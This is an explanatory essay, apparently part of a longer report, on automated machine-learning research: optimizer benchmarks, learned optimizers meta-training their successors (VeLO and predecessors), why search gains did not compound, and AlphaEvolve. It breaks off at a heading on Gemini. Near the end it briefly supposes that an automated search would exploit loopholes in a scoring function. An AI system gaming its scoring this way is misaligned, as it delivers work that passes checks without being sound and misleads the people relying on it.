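The inventors of new optimizers tend to report large gains. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) lists ten published claims of speed-ups over AdamW, eight of them twofold. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that many of these papers used a weak baseline. Several had copied the GPT-3 recipe, which became twice as fast on a model of 100 million weights when Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned only the learning rate.

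Researchers can unintentionally bias a comparison toward their own optimizer. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) points out that inventors know their own optimizer best and so probably tune it better. Lion's inventors found that it did better than AdamW at three sizes of language model. The inventors of Sophia, another new optimizer, trained a language model with 355 million weights and found that Lion did slightly worse than AdamW and that Sophia did better than both.

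Two large independent benchmarks appeared in September 2025. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models of up to 720 million weights at the Swiss university EPFL, using about 30,000 GPU-hours. They tuned each optimizer on runs of close to 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb called the Chinchilla ratio, and kept those settings for most longer runs.

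Lion did badly with small batches of 32 text passages and much better with 256. With 512, it was in a close group behind AdEMAMix and MARS, two refinements of AdamW. This fits the limit Chen and colleagues had reported. The basic version of Muon fell behind AdamW with small batches, but a version that applied weight decay to all weights did much better. On a model with 720 million weights, AdEMAMix and MARS came first.

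Wen and colleagues, at Stanford, tested AdamW and ten rivals on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion weights, with one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of text. For models up to about half a billion weights, they tuned each optimizer one setting at a time until no change helped, and they extrapolated the settings for the largest model from the smaller ones. They measured speed by how much text an optimizer needed to reach a given loss. Lion and the other optimizers that treat weights separately were close to AdamW, with an average speed-up below 1.2 times. Muon and two other matrix methods were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on the smaller models, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion weights with the most text.

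In the Stanford results, Lion's best weight decay was about 0.6 and AdamW's about 0.1, so using AdamW's setting for Lion would have made Lion look worse than it is. Two optimizers could also swap places several times near the end of training, as the learning rate fell, so a comparison halfway through a run could pick the wrong winner.

The two teams disagree about Muon and MARS. Wen and colleagues at Stanford attribute this mainly to batch size. The EPFL team's most thoroughly tuned runs used at most about 0.1 million tokens per step, while Stanford's used at least 0.4 million. MARS averages out noise, which helps most when batches are small. The Stanford team also tried higher learning rates and tuned Muon's settings separately for different parts of the network. These explanations are reasonable, but they come from one side of the disagreement, and Wen and colleagues call them initial.

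AlgoPerf, the MLCommons benchmark that introduced the kind of timed scoring used in the Edinburgh test of VeLO, compares optimizers on a wider range of tasks. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced it, arguing that progress on training algorithms had stalled for lack of a convincing way to compare them. The benchmark's tasks include image classification, speech recognition and translation, and every optimizer runs on the same hardware. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) analyses a competition that added randomly chosen variants of these tasks, which makes it harder to win by tuning for known ones. According to Wen and colleagues' summary, matrix methods and optimizers with Nesterov momentum both beat AdamW. Nesterov momentum is an older technique that mixes the latest gradient into the momentum before the step, and Lion's blend does something similar.

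Later work mostly confirms Muon's lead per token but is less clear about its lead in training time. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed 10% to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss. That is a speed-up of 1.11 to 1.18 times, close to the Stanford figure for larger models. But matrix methods take longer per step. Wen and colleagues cite work that brings this extra time below 10%, though an overhead of 10% would cancel a speed-up of 1.1 times.

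*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon and AdamW on small models. Given the same data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons. Given the same training time, Muon did better on images but AdamW did better on language, because the reference version of Muon took up more than half of the training time. Muon was also harder to tune. On a score that covers the whole validation curve, a single randomly chosen configuration would fall 13.66% short of the best result with Muon and 7.52% short with AdamW.

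Muon's advantage also seems to carry over to fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) trained models of 1.2 billion weights on eight times the Chinchilla amount of text. Models that used Muon for both pretraining and fine-tuning solved 33.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 27.8% for models that used AdamW for both. On published models with up to 14 billion weights, fine-tuning with Muon gave the higher average score in five of six cases.

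Even so, AdamW is still the standard choice. In the optimizer survey *Navigating LLM Valley*, Ranganath (2026) calls it the reference for most language-model training and warns that reported gains may shrink in fairer or larger tests. Lion's most dependable advantage is that it uses less memory. AdamW stores two extra numbers for each weight, or about 8 gigabytes for a model with a billion weights at full precision. Lion stores one, so it needs half as much. Chen and colleagues could train one vision Transformer on eight TPU chips with Lion, while AdamW needed at least 16.

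## Could a learned optimizer train its own successor?

The search behind Lion used evolution, which has no weights to train, so a better optimizer could not speed up the next search and could only serve as its starting program. The networks found by architecture search did not improve later searches either, because the controller, a small LSTM, never used them.

Architecture search came closest to a chance to improve its own controller when Zoph and Le's search designed a recurrent cell for Penn Treebank. The controller was a recurrent network, so engineers could have rebuilt it with the new cell, but NASNet's search used an ordinary LSTM again. Rebuilding it would probably have made little difference, because the searches used almost all their computation to train the candidates, and random choice performed nearly as well as the controller.

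Meta-training uses an outer optimizer to adjust a learned optimizer's weights. VeLO's outer optimizer was Adam, but if a learned optimizer replaces Adam, it trains its own successor. The gains would compound only if the successor were better than the one Adam would have produced, or arrived sooner, and the same happened again in the next round. Luke Metz and his colleagues at Google tried using learned optimizers to train learned optimizers in 2020, 2021 and 2022.

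### The comparison with compilers

Metz's team compared this line of work with compilers, which translate the code people write into instructions a processor can run. A compiler is self-hosting when it is written in the language it translates, so that it can translate itself. Timothy Hart and Mike Levin described an early example at MIT in 1962.

Suppose an old compiler translates the source code of a new one, and the resulting program takes ten minutes to translate that same source code. If the new compiler's instructions run twice as fast as the old one's, the version it compiles from its own source code takes only five. A third round produces an identical program, because the source code and translation rules haven't changed. Self-hosting shows that a compiler is complete enough to handle a demanding program, but it speeds the compiler up only once, and people have to write better rules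 to get another gain.

When a compiler translates itself, the result has to behave exactly as the source code specifies. When a learned optimizer meta-trains its successor, the result is a new set of weights that may be better or worse than its own, so performance could improve or deteriorate over several rounds. If the design and the practice tasks stay the same, though, even a perfect outer optimizer can only find the best weights for that design on those tasks.

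### 2020: about as good as Adam, for 10,000 steps

In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues built a forerunner of VeLO with one LSTM per tensor and a small network for every weight. They meta-trained it with Adam on about 6,000 small tasks, which took some 60,000 processor cores for a month. They then replaced Adam with the finished optimizer and used it to train new optimizers of the same design from random weights.

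To track the progress of the optimizers being trained, the team repeatedly had them train 100 models for 10,000 steps, with five random starts per model. They also ran the same outer training with Adam at learning rates of 0.00003, which had been used to train the original optimizer, and 0.001, the best value they had found for a run of 10,000 outer updates.

Over the first 10,000 updates, the learned optimizer's curve was similar to that of the tuned Adam. It was convenient because its learning rate needed no tuning, but it did not produce better optimizers or produce them faster. After 10,000 updates, the optimizers it was training got worse. It had itself been trained on runs of that length, and Metz and colleagues suggested that it needed longer ones.

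It also relied on a setting that people had chosen for Adam. The original meta-training limited every gradient entry to between −0.1 and 0.1, and without that limit the learned optimizer made no progress. This puzzled the team because the optimizer's design already limited its inputs.

Metz and colleagues compared the result to the first time a compiler can compile itself. The comparison is fair because their optimizer was versatile enough for an unfamiliar and difficult job, though it had no speed advantage to pass on to a successor.

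### 2021: a population that starts from nothing

Adam had still trained the 2020 optimizer, so the line began with a hand-designed rule. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, removed it. They started with ten learned optimizers with random weights and had members of this population train each other. The process worked as follows:

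1. Each optimizer gets an outer optimizer, drawn at random from the population, which updates its weights.
2. About every three hours, the program picks two optimizers and tests them on 100 tasks.
3. It keeps the weights of the better one, together with the outer optimizer that had been training it.
4. Half the time, it then swaps in another outer optimizer at random. One time in ten, it also changes how many steps of practice (200, 300, 400 or 800) go into each update.

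The run lasted ten days on 500,000 processor cores, or about 5 million core-days, nearly three times the 2020 figure. Early on, the optimizers diverged or learned very slowly. After some days they matched Adam with a single learning rate for all tasks, the best of 15 values between 10<sup>−6</sup> and 10. Their outer training then sped up, and they eventually outperformed Adam with a learning rate tuned separately for each task. Metz and colleagues described this as a positive feedback loop and called the system one of the first in machine learning to speed up its own learning by training itself.

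The loop was real, but a curve that speeds up is weak evidence of an advantage. The one-weight valley from the discussion of VeLO shows why. With steepness 1 and three steps per run, the best step size $\eta$ is 1, and the final loss is $(1-\eta)^6/2$. Now let the step size train itself, by using $\eta$ as the outer step size too:

$$\eta \leftarrow \eta + \eta\cdot 3(1-\eta)^5$$

The table starts $\eta$ at 0.01 and compares this rule with two outer step sizes that a person might set by hand.

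| Round | $\eta$, training itself | $\eta$, outer step fixed at 0.1 | $\eta$, outer step fixed at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.87 |

The self-trained step size improves by 0.03, 0.09, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.06 over five rounds. The gains grow at first because the step size used for the first round of training is very poor, so the early acceleration is not a sign of takeoff. They then shrink because the task has a best answer and the rule is getting closer to it. By round four the self-trained step size has overtaken the poor hand-set value, but a well-chosen one got much further in a single round.

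The 2021 experiment has no counterpart to the last two columns. It used Adam only as a baseline on the tasks, and nobody used Adam to meta-train the same design with the same computation, so the experiment can't show whether the loop matched or beat the ordinary method. The optimizers beat tuned Adam on the kinds of task they had been trained on. The run stopped after ten days, so we don't know how much further the loop would have gone.

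People had also designed the tests and the method of choosing winners, which the population could not change. These guided the whole process, and selection must have produced much of the improvement early on, when every outer optimizer was nearly useless.

### 2022: VeLO trains another VeLO

VeLO had far more meta-training than either predecessor, and its designers wanted to use it to speed up their own research. In an appendix to the VeLO paper, Metz and colleagues describe tests of how well it could train other learned optimizers. The tests began with optimizers that each learned to train one small image classifier and worked up to the setup that had produced VeLO.

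| What VeLO trained | Result |
|---|---|
| Small optimizers for one image task, evolution-strategies gradients (3 tests) | matched or beat tuned Adam in two, diverged in one |
| Small optimizers for one image task, backpropagation gradients (5 tests) | matched or beat tuned Adam in all, with much less stable curves |
| A small optimizer for four image tasks | matched tuned Adam |
| VeLO's own design, four image tasks, 32 tasks per update | diverged |
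| VeLO's own design, four image tasks, 128 tasks per update | much more stable, behind tuned Adam |
| VeLO's own design, full meta-training, 1.2 days | diverged after about 500 updates |
| The 2020 design, full meta-training, 3 days | kept improving |

The five rows for small tests compare VeLO with Adam as the outer optimizer. VeLO did respectably without any tuning, although a heavily tuned NAdamW beat it in the first row.

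The two full-scale runs, which used about 4,000 machines and 20,480 tasks per update, measured how well the pupil trained ordinary networks. The copy of VeLO matched tuned Adam on more than half of the evaluation tasks before it diverged, but never did better. The pupil with the 2020 design was stable but reached the same level. VeLO had beaten tuned Adam on all 83 of its main test tasks. Neither run produced a successor as good as its parent, although the evaluations differ and the pupils trained for three days, much less than VeLO's four weeks. Metz and colleagues concluded that "the goal of self-improving optimizers is currently out of reach".

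The paper's main comparison, which did not show this weakness, covered 83 of the team's 109 evaluation tasks. It left out those that involve training learned optimizers or estimating gradients with evolution strategies. On the full set, VeLO's median speed was 2.18 on the team's scale, compared with 0.78 for Adam with a tuned learning rate. At the fifth percentile, VeLO's speed was 0.02 and Adam's was 0.22. Most of VeLO's very poor results probably came from the omitted tasks.

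### Why it diverged

Metz and colleagues blame the difference between this task and the ones VeLO was meta-trained on. Based on the published sampling probabilities, only about one in 20 of VeLO's meta-training tasks involved training a toy optimizer, and these tasks were very small. Their inner runs lasted 1 to 100 steps, and each update averaged over one to eight tasks, while VeLO's own meta-training used inner runs of at least 200 steps and tens of thousands of tasks per update. None of the toy optimizers had VeLO's design.

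The team first suspected that design. VeLO's LSTM generates the weights of a second network, so its outputs multiply that network's inputs and small errors can grow quickly. The team tested the idea in the run with the 2020 design, whose LSTM doesn't generate weights, and VeLO could train that optimizer.

Noise in the outer gradients also contributed to the problem. In the test on four image tasks, averaging these gradients over four times as many tasks largely removed the instability.

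In 2021 Metz's team had been more optimistic about this. They argued that an optimizer able to handle a wide enough range of ordinary tasks could also train itself, and that their set of tasks was probably larger than necessary. VeLO was trained on more tasks and still failed to train new optimizers. One possible reason is that the 2021 program selected outer optimizers by how well the optimizers they trained performed, which directly rewarded skill at this job. An outer optimizer that diverged could be replaced within hours. VeLO's weights were fixed, so it could not adapt to the job or be replaced by a better candidate.

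### How far to trust one run

The only evidence of divergence at full scale is a single run of 1.2 days, and the team says the compute required ruled out careful study. VeLO's original meta-training is a poor control because people watched that run for about four weeks and kept changing it, lowering the learning rate, enlarging the batches and shifting the mix of tasks. Metz and colleagues call the procedure "relatively ad-hoc and not easily replicated", and they could run it only once.

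That run, which used Adam, had also become unstable. When the team saw evaluation tasks diverging, they returned to an earlier saved state and doubled the number of tasks per update from 40,960 to 81,920. They report no similar change to the self-training run, which used 20,480 tasks per update. Larger batches had helped in the small test, so using them here might have kept VeLO's copy stable for longer.

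There is stronger evidence that VeLO was no better than Adam as an outer optimizer. The team used each to train an optimizer of VeLO's own design on four image tasks, running VeLO five times and Adam three times at each learning rate. VeLO came close to the best-performing Adam but did not beat it. A larger batch might have kept the big run from diverging, but these repeated tests give little reason to expect that the successor would have beaten one trained by Adam.

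### Since 2022

As of October 2026, no later published experiment seems to have had a learned optimizer train its successor. Newer learned optimizers still depend on hand-designed ones for meta-training. *Celo* (2025) used Adam and AdamW to meta-train its own optimizer and all the learned optimizers it was compared with, trying five learning rates and three random seeds each. In 2026, Huang and colleagues meta-trained their optimizer with AdamW and also trained it to imitate hand-designed optimizers.

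Some researchers have pursued networks that modify themselves without a separate optimizer, an idea Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on since the 1980s. In *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022) built a network that keeps rewriting its own weights as it runs, and tested it on learning from a few examples and on simple games. In *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) gave more computing time to the self-modifying networks that performed better, much as the best members of the 2021 population were kept. Their networks learned to solve bandit problems (repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs) and classic control tasks. These tasks are far smaller than meta-training an optimizer for general use.

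The obstacles that stopped the Google experiments look less severe now. In *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026), a learned optimizer meta-trained on runs of 160 steps still worked on language tasks lasting 100,000 steps, whereas the 2020 optimizer failed as soon as a run exceeded its meta-training length. Meta-training also now takes little enough compute to repeat. At six and a half GPU-hours a run, ten runs of ELO's procedure with different seeds would take under three GPU-days, so a small laboratory could run the control that the 2021 experiment lacked. The potential benefit has shrunk too, since a learned optimizer that halved the time of a meta-training run would save about three hours.

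## Why did the gains not compound?

None of these projects produced a design that made the next round of design faster. Several explanations seem to fit. People had fixed the search spaces in advance, every trial took a training run, small test tasks gave misleading scores, and each search started from scratch. Architecture and optimizers were also only a small part of AI research. Some of these obstacles eased between 2016 and 2026 while others remained, which makes it possible to test a few of the explanations.

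### Cheaper trials, similar networks

The compute needed for trials fell furthest, from about 22,000 GPU-days for Zoph and Le's 2016 search to four or fewer for ENAS and DARTS by mid-2018. If that compute had been the main obstacle, searched networks should have pulled ahead soon afterwards, but DARTS only roughly matched NASNet.

Weight sharing may have made trials less reliable as well as less compute-intensive, so it may not be a clean test of whether compute held the field back. Learned optimizers, which don't share weights between candidates, are a second case. Meta-training compute fell even further between VeLO and Celo2, yet Celo2 performed about as well as the hand-designed Muon. This isn't a clean test either, because people had also reduced what Celo2 had to learn. Still, neither case suggests that compute per trial was the main thing holding the field back.

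A simpler explanation for the DARTS result is that there was little left to find. In the DARTS space, the best of Yang and colleagues' random architectures beat the average by only about half a percentage point on CIFAR-10. A perfect search could have gained that half point only once, because a second search of the same space would have returned the same network. Yang and colleagues measured this gap for one space and one dataset, but it is reasonable to infer a similar gap in the many later spaces that, according to White and colleagues, closely resemble NASNet's.

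The obvious remedy for narrow search spaces was to enlarge them, but larger spaces need more trials. White and colleagues write that in 2017 and 2018 many searches laid out the whole network at once. Those spaces could contain novel designs but were very slow to search. Repeated cells became more popular, along with chains of blocks modelled on hand-made networks such as ResNet and MobileNet. Researchers therefore kept the spaces narrow partly because trials took so much compute, which makes it hard to separate narrow spaces from limited compute as explanations.

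In Lion's search, each extra line multiplies the number of possible programs by 45 × 5 × 5 = 1,125. If each trial took a thousandth of the compute, a search that tries every program could therefore cover programs only about one line longer with the same total compute. Evolution needs far fewer trials because it builds on programs that already work, but Chen and colleagues still chose to start from AdamW. AutoML-Zero searched a much wider space, and its best program used techniques that researchers already knew.

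Most searches also discarded what they had learned. Each new controller began with random weights, even when an earlier one had spent thousands of GPU-days on a similar problem. This probably did little to stop the gains from compounding, because random choice did nearly as well as the trained controllers, which left little worth reusing. When Luke Metz's group used the learned optimizer VeLO to train its successor, it did no better than Adam. That result covers only one family of designs, so it doesn't show that reuse never helps. The knowledge that did pass between projects came from people, such as the repeated cell, weight sharing and ageing evolution.

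### What a small trial cannot reveal

*Automated Deep Learning* (Dong, Kedziora and colleagues, 2021) lists 26 architecture-search methods and the shortcuts each used to score candidates, such as training for fewer epochs, using a smaller model or sharing weights. It lists a shortcut for every method except one from 2009.

A shortcut can make a search pick something that loses its advantage on larger tasks, as happened to AutoAugment's recipes and to the programs that meta-overfitted in Lion's search. But NASNet's cells did well on ImageNet after a search on CIFAR-10, and Celo2 trained language models far larger than its practice tasks. A shortcut can also make a search pass over a method that helps only in a large run. Nobody learns of these missed methods, but work on language models suggests that they matter.

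Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and Transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million weights on web text. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the number of times more compute an old method needs to match a new one. They fitted the loss $L$ of each type of network to a curve in the training compute $C$, counted in arithmetic operations:

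$$L-1.9=A\,C^{\alpha}$$

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent $\alpha$ was −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By these exponents, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage by about 2.4, since 0.093/0.067 − 1 ≈ 0.39 and 10<sup>0.39</sup> ≈ 2.4.

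The other method that improves with scale is a rule for dividing a compute budget between more weights and more training text. In 2020, an influential paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute for more weights. The Chinchilla paper of 2022 found that weights and text should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute the newer rule saves. The savings factor is about 1.07 at 10<sup>18</sup> operations, 1.2 at 10<sup>20</sup>, and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, which they give as the compute for a typical notable model of 2023. A search that compared the two rules in runs of 10<sup>18</sup> operations would have measured a difference of about 7%, which is easily lost in noise.

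Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods hurt performance in small runs but help in large ones. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, such methods are easier to notice when each experiment uses more compute. For example, even a poorly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by an obvious margin in today's large runs.

No search found the Transformer because the spaces that Google searched before 2017 had no way to express attention. The Transformer beat the LSTM several times over even in the small runs, so a search on a proxy task could have found it if the space had included it. The Chinchilla rule is a better example of what proxy tasks miss.

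### Where the efficiency gains came from

Studies of progress in language models let us ask how much machine-found methods contributed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, the gain from 2014 to 2023 was about 22,000-fold. The compute that laboratories used grew about a millionfold over the same years, so larger runs contributed more than better methods.

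Such estimates are rough. Ho has since written in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that his paper wrongly treated all laboratories as equally good at any one time. He cites a critic who argued that the true rate might be up to nine times slower. The study also can't separate better algorithms from better data. The Transformer is the only invention whose contribution it estimates, a 7.2-fold gain that makes up about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale.

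Gundlach and colleagues broke the progress down by method. They reverted modern components one at a time in a small Transformer, measured the extra compute needed, and extrapolated the results to 2023 compute levels. The last column below uses logarithms because the gains multiply, so two successive tenfold gains each count as half of a hundredfold gain.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
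|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

People devised both of the changes that account for 88% of the total. They also devised the mixture-of-experts design, which sends each word through only a few of many sub-networks and makes up nearly three quarters of the third row on the same scale. Gundlach and colleagues took the twofold estimate of its gain from other studies. Forethought cites newer work that puts the gain at sevenfold at 10<sup>22</sup> operations, so the design may belong with the methods that improve with scale.

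The figure of 352 is an extrapolation, since the experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of 2023 budgets. Making the gap between the two exponents a quarter larger or smaller, while holding the loss at 10<sup>16</sup> operations fixed, changes the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule still account for most of the gain under these changes. This conclusion differs from Ho and colleagues' estimate that the Transformer contributed a fifth. Part of the difference probably arises because they treated the Transformer's benefit as a fixed improvement, which attributes much of its growing advantage in larger runs to the passage of time.

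*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation, that inventions have favoured large training runs because laboratories were scaling up and developed methods to suit. If so, there might be many good small-scale methods that have been neglected. Architecture search is some evidence against this, since its researchers worked at small scale for years and found mostly small gains. That evidence is limited, however, because they searched only within spaces they had designed.

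Improvements found separately also tend to overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured gains one at a time, and multiplying them together would make a modern Transformer 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM in small runs. The measured figure was 7.9 times. For four changes made to the Transformer after 2017, multiplying predicted a gain of 3.55 times, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. The steady 20% gains in the earlier compounding example would also shrink if each new part partly duplicated what an older one did.

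Measured progress can grow exponentially without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a laboratory that trains one fixed mixture-of-experts design with more compute every year. The design's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at an estimated factor of two. An exponential curve of algorithmic progress is therefore weak evidence that one improvement is producing the next.

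Much of the gain also came from training data, which architecture and optimizer searches did not touch. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han combined seven model recipes with seven text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. With 10<sup>19</sup> operations, the newest text gave a 12.0-fold gain and the newest recipe a 3.7-fold gain. They warn that better data may matter less for large models, and that new designs may have been valuable mainly for making huge runs possible. Beren Millidge reached a similar view in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Automated methods for choosing or altering training data existed, but most of those in Dong and colleagues' table were tried on image datasets.

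### Did machine-found methods contribute much?

Of the language-model components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, only Swish was found by a machine. A layer with the SwiGLU gate was 1.17 times as efficient as one with GELU and no gate. Even if Swish accounted for all of that gain, it would make up only about 2% of the 3,360-fold total on a logarithmic scale. In Google's tests, most of the gain came from the gate, which was a human idea.

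The absence of other machine-found methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gundlach and colleagues tested a short list of widely used components, stopped at 2023, and did not include Lion. Companies also keep some methods private. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) uses public test scores to estimate company-specific advantages and finds that, like shared algorithmic progress, they contributed only modestly. Training compute for the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold, far more than the estimated gains from either source. A secret machine-found method could exist, but it is unlikely to account for most of the progress at the frontier.

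Search did better in image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown, tracked the compute needed to match the ImageNet accuracy of AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012. By 2019 that compute had fallen 44-fold with EfficientNet-B0, a network that came from a search. EfficientNet-B0 needed 22 times fewer passes through the data than AlexNet and half the operations per pass. However, AlexNet had trained for longer than necessary, and the reduction is 30-fold if its training is stopped at the right point.

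So one of the field's best-known efficiency curves did end with a machine-found network. How much of the 44-fold gain came from the search is unknown, because Tan and Le did not compare their network with random arrangements of the same human-designed blocks. The 44-fold figure also excludes the compute used for the search.

### A small share of the work

Model design is one stage in a longer process. Dong and colleagues describe the rest, which includes defining the problem, collecting and preparing data, tuning, deploying the finished model and keeping it up to date. If a task takes up a share $s$ of all research effort and automation makes it $k$ times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by

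$$S=\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

If designing architectures and optimizers is 10% of the research effort and a machine does all of it instantly, the other 90% remains, so research runs at most 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 times as fast. If the machine only doubles the speed of that task, research runs about 1.05 times as fast. The 10% is an assumption, but the result doesn't change much for nearby values, and a share of 20% would give 1.25. The gain also comes only once, because after a machine does the whole task instantly, a better machine for the same task adds no more speed.

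This ceiling applies to the time that automation saves, not to the value of what it finds. Eight people wrote the paper that introduced the Transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the design accounts for most of the gains from 2012 to 2023. A search that found something comparable would have mattered enormously, even if it accounted for a small share of the field's working hours. Routine design choices took up too little of researchers' effort for automating them to speed research much. That doesn't explain why the searches found no second Transformer, and their narrow search spaces are a more likely reason.

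### Paying back the search

For a net gain, a machine-made optimizer has to save more compute than its discovery used. The break-even point is the compute used for discovery divided by the fraction saved. An optimizer that took 4,000 TPU-months to make, as VeLO did, and saves 20% of training compute breaks even after 4,000/0.2 = 20,000 TPU-months of training that people would have done anyway. A laboratory whose training would normally keep 1,000 TPUs running continuously would need 20 months to break even, or 80 months if the saving were 5%.

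| Optimizer | Compute to find or train it | Break-even point if it saves 20% |
|---|---|---|
| VeLO (2022) | about 4,000 TPU-months | 20,000 TPU-months |
| Lion (2023) | about 100 TPU-months | 500 TPU-months |
| Celo2 with ELO (2026) | 6.4 GPU-hours | 32 GPU-hours |

The 20% figure is generous. VeLO saved nothing on models above about 500 million weights, where most of the compute goes, so for large language models it would never have recovered the compute used to train it. Lion did not improve perplexity on the largest language models in Google's tests. The difficulty of recovering that training compute is a good explanation for VeLO's limited use, but it has almost disappeared for newer learned optimizers. They are still limited because they don't reliably beat the best hand-designed rule on larger models.

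### Routine tools and an early exit

Some automation worked so well that people no longer count it as a separate achievement. Google's Vizier tuning service is one example, and companies still search for network layouts that fit a particular chip. Gundlach and colleagues used a program to tune their own networks, trying eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes and fitting a curve to predict the best rate for other sizes. Studies that credit progress to named inventions leave out this kind of help, so they probably understate what automation contributed, though nobody has measured by how much. But a laboratory benefits only once from adopting a tuning service, unless tuning also leads to a better tuning service.

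Another possibility is that researchers and compute moved to language models before anyone had fully tested the approach. *Rethink the Future of AutoML*, a post on a personal blog, gives two reasons for the decline of architecture search. Transformers have a nearly fixed layout with only a few numbers to choose, and training a candidate properly takes too much compute. The post's example is a vision Transformer whose pretraining used about three billion images and hundreds to thousands of core-days on Google's chips. Only the compute explanation implies that the approach was left unfinished, because a nearly fixed layout leaves little to search for.

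Researchers do not appear to have left the field suddenly. White and colleagues count more than 1,000 papers on architecture search in about two years, though much of the work used small image datasets. Some leading researchers also kept using search when they moved to language. David So and Quoc Le, who had worked on the Evolved Transformer, went on to Primer, and Chen Liang went on to Lion. Independent teams that tested the results found small gains or none.

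The explanation that researchers stopped too early is weak for cell-based image networks, where random sampling showed that little improvement was left to find. It is stronger for VeLO, which Google could afford to meta-train only once, and for searches over optimizer programs. Lion's search lacked the matrix functions that people later used to build Muon. A search that included them might have found a similar optimizer, or it might have failed because the search space was larger. Running that search would have tested the explanation directly.

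## Do language-model systems remove the old limits?

Lion's search could not produce a matrix multiplication because its list of functions did not include one. A large language model has learned from a great deal of published code and research, so it can write any function that a programmer might, rather than choosing from a list. Since 2023, researchers have been replacing the controllers and random mutations of earlier searches with such models.

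NASNet's controller started from random weights, could only choose from preset options, and received one number as feedback for each network it proposed. A language model has already learned about Adam, separable filters and attention from its training data. It writes edits to real training code, and when the code crashes, it can use the error message to try again. One edit can change the layout, the optimizer and the learning rate together. Earlier projects mostly searched these one at a time.

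Earlier attempts suggest four things to check about each new system: who set the limits of the search, whether its developers compared it with random choice or simple tuning, whether the result held up at a larger scale, and whether anyone used it to build the next system.

### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) used a language model to rewrite a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, and kept the versions that scored well. It needed millions of samples from small models and a test that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, which edits hundreds of lines in any programming language, can test a candidate for hours on many chips, and needs only thousands of samples.

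The user supplies a working program, with markers around the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and a function that scores any version of it. The system then repeats this cycle:

1. It draws a parent program from its database, along with a few other past programs as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has added, such as equations or papers.
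3. A language model replies with edits, each giving a passage of the old code and the new code to put there.
4. The system applies the edits to produce a child program.
5. Evaluators run the child and score it.
6. The database stores the child, which can become a parent later.

These systems have the same basic structure as Lion's evolutionary search, but a language model proposes the changes instead of random mutation. Novikov and colleagues give the example of a small image classifier with three blocks and an accuracy of 86.2%. In one reply, the model doubles the number of blocks, replaces Adam with AdamW, and explains that the network needs more capacity and more protection against overfitting. AmoebaNet's evolutionary search modified one operation or connection at a time and could not change the optimizer. However, Novikov and colleagues' example only illustrates the format. It includes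 no score for the new program, and the model's reasoning is standard textbook advice.

AlphaEvolve can also score candidates in stages, so that only those that pass the easy tests go on to harder ones. Lion's search used the same kind of funnel, and both can miss designs that help only at large scale. Because AlphaEvolve tests far fewer candidates, it can evaluate each one more thoroughly. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 compute-hours per candidate feasible.

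People still decide what to search for, and that can be slow. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the team set up most of its experiments on more than 50 mathematical problems in a matter of hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts used the system for mathematics, describes many months of effort to find the constraints and rewards that steered it towards valid solutions. If a scoring function had a loophole, the search would presumably produce programs that exploit it, and the expert would then have to notice the loophole and close it.

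### What it did for Gemini

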